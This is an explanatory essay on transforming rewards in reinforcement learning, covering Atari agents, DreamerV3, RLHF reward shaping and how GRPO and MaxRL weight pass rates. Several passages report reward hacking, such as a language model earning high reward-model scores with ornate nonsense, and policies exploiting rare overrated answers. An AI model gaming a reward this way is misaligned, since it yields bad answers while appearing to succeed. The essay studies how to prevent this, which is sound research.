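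Van Seijen and colleagues found a way to remove the bias. Their agent moves its current estimate, in points, a small fraction of the way towards the new target before taking the logarithm. Over a short distance the logarithm is nearly a straight line, so averaging after the transform gives nearly the same result as averaging before it. They prove that the values converge to the true ones if this fraction shrinks to zero and the step sizes meet standard conditions. In practice they fixed the fraction at 0.1. With that setting, the gamble's value in the example above would settle at about 47.4, close to the true 50. Since negative numbers have no real logarithm, the agent learns separate values for gains and losses, converts each back into points and subtracts the losses from the gains.

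The logarithm was used to even out the differences in value between good and bad actions, and had little to do with large scores. With a low discount factor (γ), a reward many steps away contributes almost nothing to an action's value, so these differences can be thousands of times smaller in one situation than in another. On a simple task with 50 positions in a row, ordinary learning failed at low discount factors when the network had to generalise between positions, but the logarithmic version succeeded.

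DreamerV3 avoids the bias in another way. For rewards and totals, which may be random, its network predicts probabilities for a fixed set of values instead of a single compressed number. The values are spaced by symexp, so they are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. The prediction is the average of those values in points, weighted by their probabilities, so an even gamble between 0 and 100 comes out at 50. The size of the training updates doesn't grow with the size of the rewards. DreamerV3 keeps the plain symlog with a squared error for other inputs, such as sensor readings. In tests on 14 tasks, removing this way of predicting rewards and values hurt average performance, though less than removing the agent's normalisation of returns.

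*Return-based Scaling* notes that even an unbiased curve affects which mistakes a network corrects first. Under symlog with a squared error, mistaking 10 points for 20 is an error of 0.65, while mistaking 10,000 for 10,010 is an error of 0.001. A network with limited capacity will mostly correct the first kind, so it may misrank actions worth 10,000 and 10,010, even though the stated goal is unchanged.

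### What agents use now

Clipping is still common. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agent on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reports results in raw points. *AtariBench* (2026) compares vision-language models with specialised agents from a public library that clips rewards in training. The specialised agents had the highest raw scores on 14 of 16 games, so agents trained on clipped rewards can still play well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes clipping as often acceptable but warns that it changes the objective and removes information about magnitude. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that clipping hides part of the reward from the agent, which can't distinguish 1 point from 1,000.

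Newer agents can also preserve the size of rewards in their predictions but discard it when updating the policy. DreamerV3 divides its returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles whenever that range exceeds 1. Division alone would leave the goal unchanged, but the agent also earns a fixed bonus for varying its actions, so the divisor sets how much points matter relative to exploration. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recorded play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, keep the symexp-spaced predictions for rewards and values, but their policy update uses only the sign of the advantage, which here is the return minus the predicted value. They chose this so that tasks with different reward scales would get equal attention.

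Using only the sign of the difference between the score and its predicted value can change the goal when outcomes are random. Suppose one action has a 40% chance of 100 points and another has a 60% chance of 50, with 0 points otherwise. The first averages 40 points and the second 30, so the predicted value lies between 30 and 40, however often the policy picks each action. The second action scores above that prediction 60% of the time and the first only 40%. Leaving aside the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, Dreamer 4's update therefore makes the second action more likely, even though its network can predict both averages correctly.

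## What changes when a learned reward is transformed before a language model is trained on it?

A reward model's score is only an estimate, unlike a game's score, which is correct by definition. The highest scores are often the least reliable, because training favors answers that score well whether or not they are good. Several researchers therefore transform rewards before training a language model on them, mainly with a log-sigmoid, a plain sigmoid or a step function.

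### The log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derive their curve from a stated aim. They suppose that each answer has some probability of being good, and they want the policy that would result from sampling the starting model repeatedly and keeping only the good answers. By Bayes' rule, that policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × P(good | y)

Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of strength β leads to probabilities proportional to π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/β), where π₀ is the model before this training. If u(y) = log P(good | y) and β is 1, the result is π₀ conditioned on the answer being good. Other values of β raise P(good | y) to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, for example, training reweights each answer by the probability that ten independent judges would all call it good.

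It remains to define "good". Wang, Nagpal and colleagues count an answer as good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this has probability σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward. The reward to train on is therefore

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

With β at 1, training on raw rewards multiplies each answer's starting probability by the odds that the answer is good, because exp(r(y) − r_ref) equals P(good | y) divided by 1 − P(good | y). These odds can grow without limit. Training on the log-sigmoid of the reward instead multiplies the starting probability by P(good | y), which can't exceed 1.

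Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their odds are 99 and 999, so training on raw rewards multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues prefer the smaller change because a person would see little difference between two answers that almost always beat a good one, and because a reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. The two methods nearly agree for poor answers, because going from a 1% to a 2% chance of beating the reference doubles the probability and slightly more than doubles the odds.

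Subtracting r_ref also sets the zero point, which any nonlinear transformation requires. Without this subtraction, the log-sigmoid would shrink the gap between rewards of 12 and 10 to 0.00004 but leave the gap between −8 and −10 at almost exactly 2.

If a reward model learns from single answers labelled good or bad, its output r is already the log-odds that an answer is good. The right transform is then log σ(r), which requires no reference answer.

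### Choosing the reference

The derivation doesn't determine which reference to use, and the choice matters. In the egg example, the rewards are 2.2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for the twenty-minute answer C. The starting model gives each answer a third of the time. The table shows the optimal policy for β = 1.

| Reward used in training | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| Log-sigmoid, B as reference | 47% | 43% | 10% |
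| Log-sigmoid, C as reference | 39% | 39% | 22% |

If C is the reference, a hard-boiled egg counts as good half the time, so training pushes the model away from it less. If the reference were far better than all three answers, the policy would be nearly the same as one trained on the raw reward, because the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line well below the reference.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues recommend a reference that is good, realistic for the model to match, and within the range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and trained predictors of the mean and spread of the rewards. They then set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile, assuming the rewards follow a bell curve. They say this percentile was a good default in practice,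 so they chose the transformation's position from experience, while its shape follows from their assumptions.

They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, using PPO with many different KL weights. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a larger PaLM 2 model each judged the answers. Under both judges, policies trained on transformed rewards won more often than policies trained on raw rewards at every KL divergence from the starting model. At about the same divergence, the policies trained on transformed rewards produced fewer answers with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two habits to which the reward models gave higher scores.

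Part of this gain comes from how the researchers measured success. When they scored helpfulness with the larger reward model, an answer won if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, which is nearly the definition of "good" used in training. Using PaLM 2 as the judge is a more independent test, although it also counted wide and narrow wins equally.

Neither part of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the curve with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than raw rewards.

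### The plain sigmoid

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples M reference answers from the starting model and uses

u(y) = average over the references of σ(r(y) − r_ref)

They justify this with three design principles rather than a derivation. Rewards should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off, and depend on the difference from a reference. Bounded rewards help because PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, which is roughly where training begins, since the policy starts as the model that wrote the references.

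When PAR uses many reference answers, its reward is the probability that an answer beats a random one from the starting model. IPO maximises the same probability when the answers it compares against come from the starting model. PAR estimates this probability with a Bradley-Terry reward model, whereas IPO works directly from votes.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and compared several treatments of the reward. The table shows how often the language model DeepSeek-V3 preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length. The last column uses the version of each policy saved when its win rate on a separate test set was highest.

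| Reward used in training | After one full pass through the data | Best saved version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The policy trained on the raw reward ended up reward hacking, earning high rewards with bad answers. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, a hacked model wrote ornate nonsense about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". Every treatment reached about the same peak quality, so a developer could have got about as good a model as PAR's by stopping raw training at the right time. PAR made the timing matter less, which is useful when there is no trustworthy judge to show when to stop.

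Much of the protection may come from smaller rewards rather than from the sigmoid's shape. Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 is equivalent to raising β, since it only shifts and scales them, and it did almost as well as PAR. The shape seems to matter more over longer training. When Fu and colleagues continued for a second pass through the data, the rescaled version deteriorated but PAR didn't. PAR also won more often than a policy that reached similar raw rewards with a larger KL penalty.

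Comparing PAR with the log-sigmoid doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm, because the two also use different reference answers. PAR's are typical, while the log-sigmoid's is unusually good. Both curves are almost equally flat far above their references, but the log-sigmoid keeps rewarding improvements up to a higher raw reward. Fu and colleagues found that hacking began once raw rewards passed a certain level, about 6 in this experiment, so a curve that flattens at a higher reward offers less protection.

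PAR doesn't rule out reward hacking either. The KL weight was only 0.005, so raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 98% to 99% still multiplies its odds in the optimal policy by about 7. The sigmoid mostly slows training when the reward is near its maximum. On Llama3-8B with a different dataset, PAR's win rate stayed above 60% from 10,000 to 30,000 steps, but signs of hacking appeared towards the end.

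The training algorithm determines whether transforming the reward has any effect. In online DPO, the reward model only picks the better of two sampled answers, so a transformation that preserves the order of rewards changes nothing. GRPO standardises the rewards for each prompt, which cancels any shift or rescaling but not a sigmoid.

### The step

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that a KL penalty preserves the starting model's biases. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2 respectively. With β at 1, training on those values raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%. Training on values of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%.

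Choosing the reward can be treated as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's response. The developer chooses a reward function with values between 0 and some limit B, and the model responds with the optimal policy for that reward. The developer wants that policy to have the highest possible average on the user's true reward.

Raising the training reward of one answer moves probability to it from all the others. This increases the average true reward if the answer is better than the policy's current average, and decreases it if the answer is worse. The developer should therefore give the full reward B to every answer above the average and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold has to equal the average true reward of the policy it produces. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that each prompt has only one such threshold, and they estimate it from answers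 sampled from the starting model.

The table compares the three curves on five answers that the starting model gives equally often. For simplicity, the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid use the same reference. B and β are both 1, so the best threshold is 1.22.

| Reward minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
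| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

The log-sigmoid nearly removes the gap between good and excellent answers but preserves almost all of the gap between bad and terrible ones. The sigmoid flattens both ends, so replacing a terrible answer with a bad one barely raises the reward. A step function records only which side of the threshold an answer is on. If the worst answers are dangerous, that seems a strong reason to prefer the log-sigmoid.

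The step is optimal only if we limit the range of the reward instead of the KL divergence. In the political example, the reshaped reward increases the KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.00. The user's own values would produce the same policy if β were a third as large. In the five-answer example, the step achieves an average reward of 1.22, compared with 0.97 for raw rewards scaled to the same 0-to-1 range, but it moves the policy about twice as far from the starting model. If the raw rewards are scaled up until the divergences match, they achieve an average reward of 1.37.

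Training on the raw reward with a KL penalty gives the highest average raw reward of any policy with the same KL divergence, so no transform can raise that average without increasing the divergence. A transform is justified only if the average raw reward is the wrong target, or if something other than KL divergence needs limiting.

In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues replace the step with a sigmoid centred on the threshold, because a tiny change in reward near a sharp step can flip the result. This makes their method close to PAR with a different reference. They tested it by using rewards to steer models during generation, without training them. It had the highest average reward in all six comparisons, 0.10 to 0.32 above the unshaped reward. In the two comparisons that included other thresholds, their method scored 3.40 and 3.37, while a sigmoid centred on the starting model's average reward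 scored 3.30 and 3.18.

GPT-4 rated the shaped answers at least as good as the unshaped ones 67% of the time on average. That figure counts ties as successes, so an equally good method would score above 50%.

### When the reward is occasionally very wrong

A few huge errors can dominate the average raw reward, which is one reason to distrust it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true value plus error and examines when a KL penalty keeps the error under control. This depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c.

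Suppose an answer from the starting model has a probability of 1/t² of getting a reward above t, for any t above 1, and these high rewards are all errors. A policy could raise its average reward by about 10 or more by giving answers with rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred. The starting model gives such answers one time in a million, so the KL divergence is only about 0.08. The policy could get the same increase by giving answers with rewards above a million one time in 100,000, which lowers the divergence to about 0.00015. It can therefore get a large reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model, with answers that are no more valuable.

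This trick fails when the reward has a light tail. If the probability that a reward exceeds t is exp(−t), giving answers with rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred requires a divergence of about 10. Giving answers with even higher rewards less often doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the same average reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward. The formula for the optimal policy also fails for such a reward, because the average of exp(r/β) under the starting model is infinite at every β. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the average true value grow without bound.

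Two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were tested for heavy-tailed rewards. On text written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards roughly followed a light-tailed bell curve. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's rewards did too, while the larger model's results were ambiguous. A search for text that the larger model would overrate found only a small gain. Using the best such text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. These tests suggest that ordinary RLHF hasn't faced this problem, although future rewards could behave differently.

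All three curves prevent this failure because they cap the reward of each answer. Capping the average instead would make the failure worse. Once the average is near its cap, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing the KL divergence, and relying on rare answers with enormous rewards keeps the average high with the least divergence. A cap on each answer still doesn't correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model wrongly scores a bad answer at 1,000, the capped reward is about the same as that of the best correctly scored answers. This is much better than a lead of 990, but training still encourages the policy to write the bad answer.

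### Flat rewards slow learning

Capping rewards can slow training because it shrinks their variance, and Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of that variance.

A prompt with two equally likely answers whose raw rewards differ by 2 has a reward variance of 1. If the answers score 3 and 5 above the reference, the log-sigmoid reduces the variance to about 0.0004, which makes the lower limit on training time roughly 13 times longer. If they score 3 and 5 below the reference, the variance stays at 0.96. The log-sigmoid therefore shifts training from prompts the model already answers well to those it answers badly, as its designers intended. The plain sigmoid reduces the variance to about 0.0004 in both cases, so it would also shift training away from prompts where the model does badly compared with the reference. PAR largely avoids this problem at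 the start of training by taking its references from the model itself.

Razin and colleagues also show that one reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. The best reference answer also depends on the policy. If the reference stays fixed as the policy improves, more of the policy's answers fall on the flat part of the curve. This slows learning at high rewards, where PAR's designers want caution, but it would also slow real progress if those rewards were accurate.

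### Replacing scores with ranks

A developer can avoid choosing a scale by discarding the scores and keeping only the ranks. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer's calibrated reward as the probability that it scores higher than a random answer from the starting model to the same prompt, with ties counting as half. An answer at the 85th percentile gets about 0.85. If ties are negligible, the calibrated rewards of the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. Calibrated rewards stay the same under any transformation of the original reward that preserves the order of the answers.

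Training on the calibrated reward also gives the optimal policy for maximizing the win rate against the starting model, as judged by the reward model's ranking, minus a KL penalty. This is IPO's objective, except that the higher-scoring answer always counts as a win. Under PAR, an answer that scores slightly higher gets only slightly more than half a win.

That difference matters for close answers. In the egg example, A, B and C get calibrated rewards of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, and they would get the same values if B's raw reward were 0.2 instead of 2. The gaps between calibrated rewards depend instead on how often the starting model gives each answer. If it gave C, the twenty-minute answer, 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, A would get 0.995 and B 0.985. Calibration removes the reward model's arbitrary scale by discarding all information about the size of the gaps between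 raw rewards.

Training on the logarithm of the calibrated reward has the same optimal policy as best-of-N sampling, for a suitable β. A sampled answer with calibrated reward c is selected if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability c^(N − 1) when ties are negligible. The chance of selecting an answer y is therefore proportional to π₀(y) × c^(N − 1). This is also the optimal policy for a reward of log c when β is 1/(N − 1), so a β of 0.1 corresponds to choosing the best of 11 answers.

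Balashankar and colleagues show that the best transform also depends on how people will sample from the model after training. If an application shows users the best of several answers, the model should produce a few excellent ones, even if it also produces some poor ones. If attackers will try repeatedly until they get a harmful answer, the worst answers matter most. They prove that for any such sampling procedure, training on some transformed reward leads to the best policy. In general, the transform depends on the starting model, the reward model and the procedure together, but for best-of-N and its worst-case counterpart it needs only the calibrated reward as input. In experiments on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation, transforms designed for these two procedures improved win rates by 3 to 8%.

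### Changing the penalty instead

The curve also depends on how training measures change. Researchers call the divergence in the usual penalty the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence swaps the two policies and averages log(π₀(y)/π(y)) over the starting model's answers, so it becomes infinite if the policy completely drops an answer that the starting model gives. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the optimal policy under a forward penalty:

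π(y) = π₀(y) × β / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting this equal to the optimal policy under the reverse penalty shows how to exchange one penalty for the other. Training on r with a forward penalty has the same optimum as training with a reverse penalty on

−β log(λ − r(y)) + constant

This curve stretches the gaps between high rewards. In the opposite direction, training on r with a reverse penalty has the same optimum as training with a forward penalty on

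constant − β × Z × exp(−r(y)/β)

which compresses them. Z is again the number that makes the reverse-penalty probabilities add up to 1.

For the egg rewards with β at 1, the reverse penalty gives A, B and C shares of 52%, 42% and 6%, while the forward penalty gives 50%, 38% and 12%. To get the reverse penalty's shares from a forward penalty, a developer would have to shrink the reward gap between A and B from 0.2 to 0.14 and widen the gap between B and C from 2 to about 5.

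The derivation of the log-sigmoid depends on the penalty as well as on the definition of a good answer. Suppose a developer sets β to 1 and wants a policy that multiplies each answer's starting probability by p, the probability that the answer is good. The required reward is log p under a reverse KL penalty, but a constant minus a multiple of 1/p under a forward KL penalty.

Zhang and Ba extend this exchange between reward and penalty to other measures of how far the model moves from its starting point. Under the Pearson chi-squared penalty, which averages the square of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the starting model's answers, the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is a linear function of the reward, provided every probability stays positive. Getting the same result with the usual KL penalty requires replacing the reward with the logarithm of a shifted reward. Some developers who take the logarithm of a reward are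 therefore, in effect, training on the original reward with a different penalty.

The constants in these exchanges depend on all the rewards and starting probabilities for a prompt, so one fixed curve can't reproduce the effect of a different penalty across all prompts. The exchanges also describe only the optimum, and only for penalties on whole answers. Zhang and Ba instead applied the penalty at each token in experiments with a model that answers questions using a search engine. The forward version averaged 42.3% across seven datasets and the reverse version 36.4%, but adding a term that spreads probability over more tokens raised the reverse version to 42.5%.

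## How much weight do training algorithms give to a right answer?

Even when answers are graded only as right or wrong, the formula for the advantage can give progress on some questions more weight than progress on others. Depending on the formula, raising a model's pass rate (its probability of answering correctly) from 1% to 2% on one question may count as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on another, or as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

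In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that several popular algorithms each maximise an increasing function of the pass rate p, averaged over questions. The advantage determines the function. REINFORCE, the 1992 method that the others build on, maximises p. Rejection sampling, which discards the wrong answers and trains on the rest, approximately maximises log p. GRPO approximately maximises the inverse sine of the square root of p.

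### From the advantage to the objective

All three algorithms sample a group of answers to a question and then change the model's weights in proportion to the average of

Z(y) × ∇log π(y)

Z(y) is the answer's advantage, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

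The gradient ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y) / π(y). Sampling from the policy weights each answer by π(y), which cancels the division. Since R is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average of R × ∇log π(y) is the sum of ∇π(y) over all the right answers. That sum is ∇p, the gradient of the probability of a right answer. REINFORCE uses Z = R, so on average it moves the weights in the direction that raises p.

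Rejection sampling averages ∇log π(y) over only the right answers. If these make up a share p of a large group of samples, the average is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. In a large group the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

Z = (R − p)/√(p(1 − p))

Subtracting p doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so ∇log π(y) averages to zero. The average update is therefore ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). Davis and Recht note that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give the gradient of the log-odds of p.

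Each objective therefore multiplies ∇p by a weight that depends on the pass rate.

| Method | Objective | Weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 1/p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

REINFORCE gives a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of a right answer the same weight on every question. Rejection sampling gives it more weight on hard questions, and GRPO gives it more weight on hard and easy questions than on those in the middle. Under rejection sampling's objective, log p, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. Under GRPO's objective, it counts as much as going from 50% to about 54%, or from 98% to 99%.

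The size of an update depends both on these weights and on how easily the pass rate p can be moved, and p is harder to move near 0 or 1. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per question, the log-odds of a right answer, the slope of p is p(1 − p). The gradient for each question is the weight times this slope.

| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
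| REINFORCE | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In this policy, REINFORCE makes almost no update on a question with a 1% pass rate, even though its objective counts progress there as much as anywhere else. GRPO's updates are also largest at a 50% pass rate, but they vary less with the pass rate. Only rejection sampling makes its largest updates on the hardest questions.

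### What small groups change

In practice, groups often contain 8 or 16 answers, which weakens the emphasis on hard questions. At a pass rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no right answer, and the model then learns nothing about how to answer the question under any of the three algorithms. The average weight on a question with this pass rate is about 15 under rejection sampling instead of 100, and about 3.7 under GRPO instead of 10.

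Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out GRPO's exact update for any group size. If k of G answers are right, the update is

(√(k(G − k))/G) × (average ∇log π of the right answers − average ∇log π of the wrong ones)

The first factor is the group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. Without the division, the factor would be squared. Since it never exceeds 1/2, squaring it shrinks every update, and it shrinks updates by the largest proportion when a group's answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. One right answer in eight gives a factor of 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it, while four in eight give 0.50 and 0.25.

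In the simple policy above, a group of 8 answers gives 93% of the large-group update at a pass rate of 50%, but only 54% at a pass rate of 5%. Reaching 95% takes 11 answers at the 50% pass rate and 69 at the 5% pass rate. Bay and Yearick also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured pass rates. With groups of 8, 44% of groups would contain only right answers or only wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise very hard and very easy problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

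### The case for the logarithm

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) call log p the principled objective, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. Ordinary classifiers learn by maximising the log-probability of the correct label. Developers can't compute p directly for a language model that reasons before it answers, because they would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that leads to a right answer. Tajwar and colleagues regard reinforcement learning on p as a workaround for this difficulty rather than a better aim.

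They connect the two objectives through pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. All k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The logarithm has the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

and therefore

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ∇pass@2/2 + ∇pass@3/3 + …

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p, where p is the probability of a right answer. Dividing by k leaves weights on ∇p of 1, 1 − p, (1 − p)² and so on for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and these sum to 1/p, the weight in maximum likelihood. Keeping only the first term gives REINFORCE, so Tajwar and colleagues describe standard reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

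Averaging over the right answers in a group of N gives, in expectation, exactly the first N terms of the series for log p. Larger groups therefore bring the objective closer to log p, whereas under REINFORCE they only reduce noise. The practical version, MaxRL, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by that mean, which gives the first N − 1 terms. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 7 under MaxRL, 2.65 under GRPO and 0.875 if the mean is only subtracted.

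Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform to p itself. They point out that log p has its usual interpretation as a likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer. They also argue that the choice wouldn't matter for a flexible enough model trained to the optimum, because every increasing function of p is highest when the model always answers correctly. They compare the dispute to choosing between two standard losses for classifiers, neither of which is best for every task.

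The logarithm has a clear meaning even when a question has many correct answers. If p is the pass rate on a question, maximising the average of log p is the same as maximising the product of the pass rates, which is the probability that the model gets every question right when it answers each one once. Pass rates of 90% and 10% on two questions give a 9% chance of getting both right, while 50% on each gives a 25% chance, although the average pass rate is the same. So the average of p is the right objective for a developer who wants as many correct answers as possible, and the average of log p is right for one who needs every answer to be correct. Calling the log p objective maximum likelihood doesn't show which of these a developer should want.

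### What the experiments settle

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where log p can be computed exactly. A network trained with REINFORCE did not meaningfully improve on its low initial pass rate, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched ordinary training on the correct labels.

The researchers then trained a 3-million-parameter model on a million mazes, comparing MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers in its group. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. Both results held whether the model had one attempt at a maze or several.

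A 360-million-parameter model trained on a fixed set of grade-school maths problems improved faster at first with RLOO and GRPO than with MaxRL. Performance with RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, while MaxRL overtook both at about 30 passes and was still improving at 50. RLOO and GRPO made the model better at answering correctly in one attempt, but they reduced its chance of finding a right answer in many attempts (pass@k) to well below the starting model's.

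The largest runs used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, 16 samples per question and four maths benchmarks. MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was higher than both the starting model's and GRPO's. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k, assuming a perfect checker picks out the right answer.

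These results are strong evidence that the transform affects how training goes, even though the transforms share the same optimum. They don't show that log p is the best transform. The main comparison at the largest scale was with GRPO, so it is better evidence about the logarithm versus the arcsine than about the logarithm versus p. With 16 samples, MaxRL was also far from a true logarithm. It gave a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time a weight of about 14, instead of 100.

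Zheng (2026) points out in *RL2ML* that changing the transform also changes the size of the updates, so methods compared at the same learning rate may differ only because one takes larger steps. This matters less with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because it largely cancels a uniform change in size. But Adam doesn't cancel the extra noise in updates that depend on a few lucky answers.

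Zheng places the objectives in a family that weights each question by p^(−γ), where p is the pass rate. Setting γ to 0 gives the objective p, setting it to 1 gives log p, and larger values favour hard questions more. The value of γ determines how far a group of answers moves the model in the average direction of its right answers. When γ is 0, a group with one right answer in 32 moves the model 1/32 as far as a group with 32 right answers. When γ is 1, both groups move it equally far, although the first relies on a single answer that may have been right by luck. When γ is above 1, the first group moves it further. Zheng shows mathematically that the best γ depends on how developers measure success, how easily each pass rate changes and how noisy the updates are, so log p is not generally the best objective.

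### Training for several attempts

Pass@k is a reasonable objective when a user can draw k answers and check them, as with programs that come with tests. The transform then follows from how people will use the model. For k = 8, the weight 8(1 − p)⁷ is 7.5 at a pass rate of 1%, 3.8 at 10% and 0.06 at 50%. A question that the model gets right half the time hardly needs more training, because at least one of eight attempts is already right 99.6% of the time.

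With its first 16 terms, MaxRL's objective matches the average success of a group of users in which 30% try once, 15% try twice, 10% try three times and so on up to 16 tries. This cut-off comes from the number of samples in training, not from how users behave. The full logarithm can't be an average over users, because its weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum.

Several researchers had instead modified GRPO's advantages by hand to improve pass@k. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, work out what such modifications maximise. In large groups, one of them maximises (2/k) × arcsin(√pass@k), which applies GRPO's transform to pass@k instead of p.

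Their method also works in reverse. To maximise a chosen function F(p), a developer computes the group's pass rate and sets the advantage to

F′(group pass rate) × (R − group pass rate)

where F′ is the slope of F. This is a one-line change to existing GRPO code. In small groups the resulting update is generally biased, because the slope of F at a noisy pass rate isn't, on average, its slope at the true one.

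Another modification multiplies GRPO's advantage by 1 minus the group's pass rate, which makes the objective arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = 1/2, so Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret it as a guard against overfitting to questions the model already answers well. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 language model, did much the same thing by sampling questions in proportion to their failure rates. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also propose adding a multiple of the entropy of p, a measure of uncertainty that also peaks at 1/2. If the multiple is large enough, the objective is highest at a pass rate below 100%. It then no longer has the same optimum as p, so Davis and Recht's argument that the choice of objective is harmless in the long run doesn't apply.

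In a small test, Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on sums such as a × b + c × d, with eight samples per problem. Training for a larger k raised the success rate when the model had many attempts but lowered it when it had few, and the gains shrank as k grew. The entropy version had the highest success rate on single attempts but fell behind when the model had repeated attempts.

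MaxRL showed no such trade-off in its maths experiments. A likely reason is that log p never gives a question less weight than p does, while pass@8 almost stops training on questions with a pass rate of 50%.

### Graded rewards

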